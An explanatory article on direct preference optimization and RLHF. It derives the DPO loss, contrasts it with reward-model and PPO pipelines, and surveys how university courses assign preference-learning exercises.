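# Direct preference optimization as the default classroom exercise in preference learning

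## Preference data, reward models, PPO and DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. A group at Stanford published it in May 2023, and many university courses on language models now use it as their only coding exercise in learning from human preferences. The older method first trains a second network to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores. Most people call this older method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some writers use the name loosely to include DPO.

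### One preference pair

Both methods start from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other refers vaguely to light and the atmosphere and concludes that "it's basically just physics". An annotator picks the first.

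Comparisons are useful for training because a program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not whether a poem is good, and nobody has managed to write "helpful" down as a formula. People can still tell which of two responses is better, and they find this far easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main reasons the data work so well. Some data sets include a mark out of five for each response, but common practice is to train on the ordering. Some projects have asked annotators how strongly they prefer one response, on an eight-point scale, and then kept only which response they preferred for training.

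The label "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the alternative shown. Both responses may be correct, or both wrong, as Lambert points out. Annotators also disagree. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

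### The language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, the situation is the prompt x, and the action is the response y, so π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

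Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because a raw model only continues text. When Lambert gave a raw model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and calendar trivia. In SFT, developers train the model to imitate example responses, token by token, until it answers in the expected form. They then usually freeze a copy of the result as the reference model, and later training discourages the policy from drifting too far from it.

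Training is offline when it uses a data set fixed in advance, and online when the policy generates new responses during training and is updated on them. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term strictly, for responses from the latest version of the policy. People who build preference data sets, as Lambert notes, use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Pairs from the SFT model are therefore strictly on-policy only until the first update, but they stay on-policy in the looser sense for some time after.

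### From pairs to scores

A preference pair contains no number, and an optimizer needs one. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It could fail if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

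A reward model is a network that outputs the score. The usual recipe takes a copy of the SFT model, removes the last layer (the one that produces next-token probabilities) and puts in a layer that produces a single number. Developers then fit it to preference pairs by minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser).

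Made-up scores for the blue sky example show how the loss behaves. Early in training, the network gives the Rayleigh answer 0.5 and the vague answer 1.5. The gap is −1, so the network assigns a probability of 0.27 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 1.31. Later the scores have swapped, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the gap grows to 3, the loss drops to about 0.05. The gradient that widens the gap also shrinks, from 0.73 to 0.27 to 0.05, so the pairs that the network gets wrong influence training most. This is ordinary two-way classification, and Lambert implements the loss in three lines of code.

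### The two-stage pipeline in InstructGPT

Researchers applied RLHF to Atari games in 2017, to language models in 2019 and to summarization in 2020. InstructGPT then made it the standard method. After SFT on about 13,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues carried out the two stages as follows.

The first stage was the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the pairs from one ranking are closely related. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved this. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion, partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted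 the choices of labelers whose rankings they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other roughly as often.

The second stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In each round, the current policy wrote responses to a batch of 512 prompts and the reward model scored them. The training program then subtracted a penalty for drift and updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The full run took 500 rounds and produced 256,000 responses. The two stages can also repeat, with labelers comparing responses from the improved policy to train a new reward model, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the SFT models.

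The quantity that the second stage tries to make as large as possible is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of responses that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same responses of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the reference model does. A larger β penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version with an extra term that continued training the model on ordinary pretraining text, which limited the drop in performance on standard benchmarks.

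Their β was only 0.02, but the penalty can still be large because the log ratio adds up over tokens. In a response of 200 tokens, if the policy makes each token 1.2 times as probable as the reference model does, the sum is about 36 and the penalty about 0.73, which would cancel most of a one-point gain in reward. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted to, and because without the penalty the policy could end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

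### What PPO adds

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) predates InstructGPT and tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. When a program takes several update steps on one batch of data, the policy changes with each step and the data becomes outdated. Large steps on outdated data can make the policy much worse, and PPO addresses this problem. InstructGPT's training, for example, split each batch of 512 into eight smaller ones and took a step on each. By the eighth step the policy had changed seven times, but the responses still came from the policy as it was before the first step.

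PPO uses clipping as a safeguard against large policy changes. For every token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the policy generated it, and with the usual setting it removes the incentive to move that ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and the response turned out well, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the response turned out badly, lowering the probability helps only down to 8%. Changes in the wrong direction still count in full, so later steps can undo them. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39, worse than random, without any clipping or penalty. One task, a running robot, was responsible for the negative average, and none of the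 tasks involved language.

Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty because both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping compares the current policy with the policy from a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. A policy that takes only small steps could still be far from the reference model after 500 rounds, and only the KL penalty would measure that distance.

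PPO also uses a value network, which predicts how much reward to expect. The update depends on the advantage, roughly the reward minus this prediction. A score of 1.5 gives a negative advantage on a prompt where the policy normally gets 2, and a positive one where it normally gets 0. Without such a baseline, the updates become very noisy. InstructGPT's value network had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. In total, the second stage uses four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and value network.

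The results seemed to justify the effort, because labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### DPO and its welcome in 2023

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the KL-penalized objective and the Bradley-Terry assumption but removes the separate reward model, the value network and sampling during training. This leaves two of the four networks, the policy and the reference model. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known formula. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs, with a classification loss much like the one for a reward model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat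 the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters. Because DPO and PPO share an objective, they have the same ideal policy, but this does not guarantee that both reach it from a limited set of pairs.

The timing helped a great deal. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, many groups were struggling to build open replications of the RLHF pipeline when the paper appeared, and most open models called "aligned" had only had SFT. Lambert estimates that human preference data at the scale companies used cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and many people had convinced themselves that instruction tuning was enough. The DPO paper adds a small piece of evidence that open RLHF was in poor shape. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available model trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found no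 prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than an untuned base model. They were promoting a rival method, but they had not trained the PPO model themselves.

No notable model used DPO until the fall of 2023, when people worked out that it needed a surprisingly low learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then used it, followed by many other open models. This is Lambert's account, and he has a personal stake in it. He worked on both models, and Christopher Manning, who co-authored the DPO paper, apparently thanked him for "saving DPO". SLiC-HF, an earlier method of the same type, never became popular. Lambert thinks DPO's main effect was to lower the barrier to entry, since people could now write a preference-training method from scratch and get it working on a toy example.

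A working toy example is roughly what an instructor wants from a homework assignment. Building the two-stage pipeline and implementing DPO both train a model on human preferences, and both can start from the same objective, but students do different work in each and may learn different things. For the two-stage pipeline, a student has to fit a scorer, generate responses from a policy, and see how optimizing for a higher score changes them. For DPO, a student computes four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and combines them in one loss.

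## What university courses assign

Many students who do a DPO assignment never write the loss function themselves. Their instructors or a software library supply it, and the students work on the data, settings and analysis. Assignments differ so much in this and other ways that judging whether DPO is the default requires reading them.

Nobody seems to have published a census of what language-model courses assign. This section draws on a sample of eleven assignments from eight universities, nearly all from 2024 to 2026, along with some schedules and lecture plans. Schedules alone are a poor guide because instructors use "RLHF" loosely. National Taiwan University, for example, put the term in the titles of two homeworks in which DPO is the only preference method students run.

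### DPO without a reward model

Ohio State University's *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) is the most thorough of the DPO assignments. Students train Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, with SFT and then with DPO, using public data sets for both. They then compare the model before and after DPO on instruction following, safety, grade-school math and coding, and look for new failures as well as gains.

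Doing the main part of the project well earns about 70% of the grade. For the rest, students choose one or two extensions from a long list that includes a comparison of DPO with PPO. The starter code contains an implementation of DPO, which students extend, and a script for training a reward model, which only students who take the PPO route need. A student could get full marks without training a reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

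The two homeworks from National Taiwan University are much smaller. *Machine Learning HW7 RLHF* (spring 2025) is about whether it is ethical for AI to generate art in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The training set has 50 questions, each with one answer in favor and one against, all written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Students run supplied DPO code on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They choose the share of pairs in which the answer in favor counts as chosen, the number of pairs, and the number of passes over the data. They then check how the model's opinion has changed and whether the change carries over to Disney-style art, Bach-style music or questions in Chinese.

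Reading questions on InstructGPT, DPO and newer reinforcement learning methods are worth 5.5 of the homework's 10 points, more than the training runs. In one, a reward model scores the chosen response 3.0 and the rejected one 1.3, and students calculate the loss (about 0.17). Another is about the symptoms of over-optimization in ChatGPT. The homework covers reward models only in these reading questions.

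In the fall homework, National Taiwan University's *GenAI-ML HW7 SFT & RLHF* (2025), students teach a model which of ten foods their professor would eat with cilantro, using 50 questions per food. They sort the foods into liked and disliked, run DPO five times with different settings, and answer four multiple-choice questions. The homework also has an SFT half, which starts from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The DPO half starts from Google's instruction-tuned version rather than the model students trained with SFT.

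In UNC Charlotte's *ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026), students use DPO to make a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answer English questions in Spanish. They machine-translate the supplied English answers to 1,000 questions, then mark each Spanish version as chosen and the English one as rejected. They train the model by adapting a script that calls the DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library.

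In these last three assignments, the labels don't come from people reading two responses and choosing the one they prefer. The Charlotte labels follow a rule about language, and the Taiwanese students set the labels to suit each experiment (in one cilantro run, the professor likes all ten foods). The data therefore lacks the disagreement among annotators that Ouyang and colleagues measured, and a student could conclude that preference labels are cleaner than they are.

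Yale's natural language processing course, CPSC 477, set an earlier DPO homework (Yale, 2024). It has a written part on concepts and a coding notebook. In the notebook, students implement a training pipeline, fine-tune language models with DPO and test them on text classification. Students apparently write much of the training code themselves.

The same pattern exists outside universities. Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise*, part of a free online course, has learners train the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. The script is complete except for the learner's username, and it again uses TRL's DPO trainer.

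### Courses that keep the reward model

Two Stanford courses cover both DPO and the longer route through a reward model, and students in both write the DPO loss themselves. In one of them, the reinforcement learning course *CS 234* (2024), the assignment involves no language model. Students work with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They implement a reward model and train a policy against it with PPO, then implement DPO and compare the two. The coding for each route is worth 25 points. Students have already applied PPO in the previous assignment, so the reward model is the main new component of the longer route.

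*RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models* is the default project in CS224R, Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course. It is undated but probably from 2025, because all its deadlines fall on weekdays that year and two would fall on Saturdays in 2026. Students implement SFT, DPO, a Bradley-Terry reward model and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), all on Qwen 2.5 0.5B. RLOO is a simpler alternative to PPO that needs no value network, because it compares the reward of each response with the average for the other responses sampled from the same prompt. This is the only assignment in the sample that requires students to implement both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model for a language model.

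Carnegie Mellon students build the two-stage pipeline, not DPO, in *Assignment 7* of Large Language Model Systems, which csdiy.wiki's *CMU 11-868* lists as a graduate course. The assignment is undated. Students write the loss for a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small pretrained network, and train the model on Anthropic's preference data. They then write a trainer, modeled on the open-source framework VERL, that optimizes GPT-2 against the reward model. For full credit, the reward model must pick the preferred response in at least 60% of validation pairs. This is a modest requirement, since guessing would get 50% and InstructGPT's reward models reached about 70%.

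*Using RL to Finetune a Language Model* (Bereyhi, 2025), a project topic at the University of Toronto, has students implement PPO for a model no larger than GPT-2 small. The reward can come from an existing sentiment classifier or from simple rules, such as a penalty for repetition, but each group has to modify it in some way. Students sample from the policy and watch the reward change, and they do not need to use preference pairs.

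Colorado State University's *Course Outline* lists a lecture on offline preference optimization that covers DPO and takes its title from the DPO paper's subtitle. The sixth programming assignment, released five days later, has students code a reward model. In Taiwan, by contrast, students run DPO and read about the reward model.

### CS336 and the turn to checkable answers

Stanford's CS336 complicates the claim more than any other course. Students build a language model almost from scratch over five assignments, the last of which is on alignment. In 2024, that assignment had them annotate instruction-tuning data and then "implement and apply RLHF" (Stanford, 2024). "RLHF" here probably meant DPO, because an optional handout from the following year, *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (Stanford, 2025), is subtitled "Instruction Tuning and RLHF" and has DPO as its only preference method.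 The handout's links to instruction data lead to a folder for the spring 2024 assignment, so the staff seem to have reused the old assignment. They must have changed at least the model, because the handout uses Llama 3.1, which came out after the 2024 course had ended.

If that is right, DPO went from required to optional within a year. Stanford (2025) made reinforcement learning on math problems the required part and put DPO in "Optional Part 2". The required handout, Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025), uses competition problems and Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small model that its developers had already trained heavily on math. Students apply three methods:

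- SFT on worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.
- Expert iteration, in which the model writes solutions and students fine-tune it on the ones that reach the right answer.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO.

GRPO replaces PPO's value network with a comparison inside a group of samples. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to one problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.25. The correct solutions get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The original version also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A program computes the reward by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a reference. The program has to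 treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, but no human has to judge the answers.

CS336 students train a policy on its own samples, which students implementing DPO never have to do. They do not fit a reward model to human preferences. The staff found their models too small to benefit from combining SFT and reinforcement learning, so students do not run the two in sequence.

Stanford kept the same division in spring 2026. The two relevant lectures were both titled "Alignment" in 2024, but by 2026 one of them was titled "Post-training - RLVR". RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for training on checkable answers.

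NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts the required part with Stanford's permission. The NYU staff dropped expert iteration and added Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They left out the preference part and pointed interested students to Stanford's website. The third homework in the University of Washington's CSE 599O, a course on systems for machine learning, is "post-training with distributed reinforcement learning".

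GRPO also appears in the courses that require DPO. It is a bonus task at Charlotte and a reading topic at National Taiwan University, and Ohio State lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among its extensions. These additions suggest that courses are moving toward GRPO, but the evidence for required assignments is limited. The sample has only two, at Stanford and NYU, and they share one design because NYU copied Stanford's.

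In CS336, DPO is still the only method students can code for learning from preference pairs, though they can now finish the course without coding it. GRPO has not replaced DPO as an exercise in preference learning, because the GRPO exercise uses math problems with reference answers, which involve no preferences.

### The assignments side by side

The table shows what students must do. The Ohio State and CS224R entries apply to students who take the default project instead of proposing their own, and the Toronto entry applies to students who pick this topic.

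| Course and term | Required work | Model | Train a reward model? | Sample from the policy during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale CPSC 477, spring 2024 | DPO | Not named | No | No |
| National Taiwan University, Machine Learning, spring 2025 | DPO with supplied code | Llama 3 8B | No | No |
| National Taiwan University, GenAI-ML, fall 2025 | SFT and DPO with supplied code | Gemma 3 4B | No | No |
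| UNC Charlotte ITCS 6101/8101, spring 2026 | SFT and DPO with a library | Qwen, 0.5B and 0.6B | No | No |
| Ohio State *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* | SFT and DPO | Llama 3.2 1B | No | No |
| Stanford CS234, spring 2024 | Reward model with PPO, and DPO | Robot policy | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford CS224R, probably spring 2025 | SFT, DPO, reward model and RLOO | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Yes | Yes |
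| Carnegie Mellon 11-868, *Assignment 7*, undated | Reward model and PPO | DistilBERT, GPT-2 | Yes | Yes |
| Toronto ECE1508, fall 2025 (Bereyhi) | SFT and PPO | DistilGPT2 or similar | No | Yes |
| Stanford CS336, spring 2025 | SFT, expert iteration and GRPO | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | No | Yes |
| NYU, Building LLM Reasoners, spring 2026 | SFT and GRPO | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | No | Yes |

In eight of the eleven assignments, students train a model on preference pairs. Seven of those eight require DPO, and three require a reward model. The word "default" therefore describes DPO's place in preference-learning practice fairly well, at least in this sample. It is less accurate for what students must code after SFT, since four of the eleven assignments do not require DPO.

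The subject of the course seems to predict the assignment better than the year does. The five assignments that require DPO without reinforcement learning come from courses on language or on machine learning in general. Courses on reinforcement learning still have students train a policy on its own samples, as do the systems courses at Carnegie Mellon and Washington, where running generation and training together is a large part of the engineering problem. As a result, students who do only DPO have often never trained a policy on its own samples in any other assignment.

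Lectures cover more than the coding assignments do, so students may know what a reward model is without ever having trained one. The plan for a 2026 lecture in CS224N, a natural language processing course at Stanford, covers RLHF, InstructGPT and the limitations of reward modeling before DPO. A lecture in an AI safety course at UC San Diego lists RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, DPO and SFT as popular approaches to alignment.

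The sample is biased. Searching for DPO assignments favors courses that use DPO, and many courses keep their assignments behind a login. Three of the eleven come from Stanford and two from a single university in Taiwan. The sample also lacks dedicated alignment courses, including ARENA (a training program for people who want to work on AI safety), Stanford's CS329H and Harvard's AI safety course. These might well cover reward models in more depth, and adding a few of them could noticeably change the proportions.

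The word "increasingly" is the hardest part of the claim to support. DPO assignments did not exist before May 2023, and Yale and CS234 both had one by spring 2024, so their number certainly grew at first. It is unclear whether the share of courses that use DPO is still growing. CS336, the only course here with documents from three consecutive years, moved DPO out of the required work. National Taiwan University kept DPO, and its fall 2025 slides cite a 2024 homework as the source of part of their explanation. Ohio State and Charlotte both required DPO in spring 2026, while NYU left it out that term.

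## The DPO exercise step by step

A student who writes DPO from scratch needs a function that computes log-probabilities and about three lines of code for the loss. The harder part is understanding why those lines train a policy toward the same goal as the two-stage pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues give the proof in their paper, and Lambert goes through the same algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*.

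### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the second stage of the pipeline, where the goal is a high average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is itself an average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β]

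All logarithms here are natural. Because r / β equals log exp(r / β), the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). The whole expression now looks like a new KL divergence, between the policy and a version of the reference model that gives extra weight to high-reward responses. It isn't quite one, because the reweighted probabilities don't add up to 1. Their sum is

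Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

and dividing by it solves the problem. What remains to minimize is a true KL divergence minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 1 for A and 2 for B. The best policy raises B's probability to about 0.40 with β = 1, and to more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

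Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, because the sum in Z(x) covers every possible response. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow 10^50 sequences. The way around this is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, the log ratio for B is about 0.70 and log Z(x) is about 1.30, which add up to B's reward of 2.

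The next step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Everything left on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. To get a loss, one replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and looks for parameters that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible:

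loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the loss for a reward model, with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) in place of the network's score. That quantity is the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y) below.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that using rewards of this form isn't limiting, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and such an amount changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof covers only what a policy can represent, so a policy fitted to a limited set of pairs could still score new responses differently from a separate reward model.

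### The code and the gradient

In PyTorch, the loss for a batch of pairs looks like this:

```
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)).mean()
```

The four inputs to the loss are log-probabilities of whole responses, and computing them takes more care than computing the loss itself. At each position, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program converts these scores to log-probabilities, selects the one for the token that comes next, and sums the selected values over the response. A common mistake is to be off by one position, since the output at each position predicts the next token. When a batch contains responses of different lengths, the program also needs a mask, a row of ones and zeros that leaves the padding out of the sum.

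The gradient explains how the loss changes the policy. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out, and for one pair the gradient is

−β w (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)), where w = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))

Each update moves against the gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so the chosen response can still become less likely while the loss falls. This problem is called likelihood displacement.

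The weight w is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. Pairs that this reward ranks wrongly therefore get most of the influence, as they do in reward model training.

The weight also prevents a worse failure. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that only raises chosen responses and lowers rejected ones can keep improving its objective by making rejected responses less and less probable. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method on Reddit summaries, and the model produced long runs of the word "when". The DPO weight shrinks a pair's contribution to the gradient once the margin is large.

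Students who check their derivation against the paper should use the gradient in the main text. In the appendix, Rafailov and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses inside σ, which would give the largest weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### One pair with numbers

In this made-up pair, training has begun and β is 0.1.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
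| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −55 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −64 | −56 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or 0.554, and the weight is 0.426. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0, the weight 0.5 and the loss ln 2, or 0.693. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now about 55 times as probable as it was under the reference model, while the rejected response is only 2.7 times as probable.

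A starting loss of 0.693 is a useful check, because any other value suggests that the policy and the reference model differ when they should be the same. It doesn't detect swapped chosen and rejected responses, because the margin still starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. Training then teaches the policy to favor the rejected responses.

The numbers also help explain where the KL penalty has gone, a common puzzle. The loss contains no KL term, but it still contains β. With β = 0.1, the two log ratios must differ by 3 to give a margin of 0.3. With β = 0.5, the setting Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, they need to differ by only 0.6. A larger β therefore lets the policy reach the same margin while staying closer to the reference model. At the log-probabilities in the table, β = 0.5 would give a margin of 1.5 and a weight of only 0.18.

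### The task in CS336

Stanford's optional CS336 handout is a good example of the full exercise, because students must write the loss and training loop themselves. Before DPO, they test the base Llama 3.1 8B model on four benchmarks and fine-tune it on instruction data. They then load two copies of the resulting SFT model, one as the policy and one as the reference model.

Students start by combining four files from HH, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They drop every conversation with more than one human message, because the two versions of a longer conversation can differ in what the human wrote as well as in the responses. They then read three random pairs about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, describe how the chosen and rejected responses differ, and say whether they agree with the annotators. Anthropic deliberately let the annotators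 decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so a student may reasonably disagree with them.

Students next write the loss function, which handles one pair at a time. It puts the prompt and responses into the same template as in SFT, adds an end-of-sequence token to each response, and returns the loss. A unit test checks the result. As a shortcut, course staff suggest adding up log-probabilities over the entire text without masking the prompt. This works because the log-probability of the entire text is the log-probability of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt. Under a given model, the prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when students subtract one total from the other. There is also no padding to mask, since the function handles only one pair at a time.

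The shortcut gives the correct loss, but a student who wants to plot the log-probability of the chosen response by itself, for instance to watch for likelihood displacement, still needs the mask. Without the subtraction, the sum would include the prompt, whose probability also changes during training.

Stanford's staff suggest putting each model on its own GPU and accumulating gradients over 64 pairs before each update. They also suggest β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate they used for SFT. The optimizer is RMSprop, because the more common AdamW would not fit in memory without further tricks. All of these settings match the defaults in the DPO paper, so students can start from values that have already worked. Students train for one pass over the data, hold out about 200 pairs for validation, and save the version with the highest validation accuracy.

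Students then repeat the four benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, chooses between the responses of the student's model and GPT-4 Turbo to each of a set of instructions. Students also report a win rate corrected for length. In SimpleSafetyTests, the same judge decides whether responses to harmful requests are safe. HH contains examples of both following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so students can hope for gains on both benchmarks. The other two, GSM8K for grade-school math and MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge questions, test for an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities from preference training.

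### Two ways to count a correct pair

Stanford's CS336 staff describe validation accuracy as the accuracy of the implicit reward model, but the calculation they prescribe compares the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses and leaves out the reference model. The two measures can disagree, as they do on the pair in the table. The policy gets this pair right by implicit reward, since 0.4 is higher than 0.1, but wrong by raw log-probability, since −60 is lower than −55 and the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one.

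*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) includes a theorem that gives the exact loss at which the ranking by raw log-probability flips. Here, the reference model favored the rejected response by 8 in log-probability (−56 against −64). For the policy to rank the two responses equally, the margin must reach 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, where the loss is 0.371. At any loss between 0.371 and 0.693, the policy ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by raw log-probability. If the reference model had favored the rejected response by 30, the loss would have to fall below 0.05 for the policy to rank the two equally.

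In practice, DPO seldom gets that far. Chen and colleagues trained three older models on HH, the same data as in CS336. For Pythia 2.8B, they report that when the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Length makes the raw measure look worse, because chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. A CS336 student whose code is correct might therefore see an almost flat accuracy curve, perhaps below 50%, and spend hours looking for a bug.

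Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy by raw log-probability matters more in practice than accuracy by implicit reward, because people sample responses from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. But even an ideal policy doesn't have to rank every pair correctly by raw log-probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 0.1, the ideal policy for the pair in the table would favor the chosen response only if more than 69% of people preferred it. With a narrower majority, the ideal policy would leave the rejected response more probable because of the KL penalty.

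This explains only a small part of the low scores. On a data set with several annotators per pair, Chen and colleagues found that four well-known open models had raw accuracies of 40% to 42%. They calculated that ideal training would typically have reached 93% to 99%. The gap is very large, although the ideal figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers treated a preference as nearly certain whenever all annotators agreed.

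Raw accuracy is also a doubtful basis for choosing which version of the model to save. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, its raw accuracy and its win rate (judged by GPT-4) rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The version that CS336 students save could therefore score lower on AlpacaEval than an earlier one. With 200 validation pairs, an accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could change the ranking of versions with similar accuracy.

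Students who use the TRL library see the other measure. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the library's documentation, defines the logged accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The library reports the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately. A student at UNC Charlotte, where the homework uses TRL, and a student in CS336 could therefore report quite different accuracies for the same model. Switching between the measures takes almost no extra computation, since the loss already requires all four log-probabilities, and students would probably learn more from plotting both than from either curve alone.

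### What students practice

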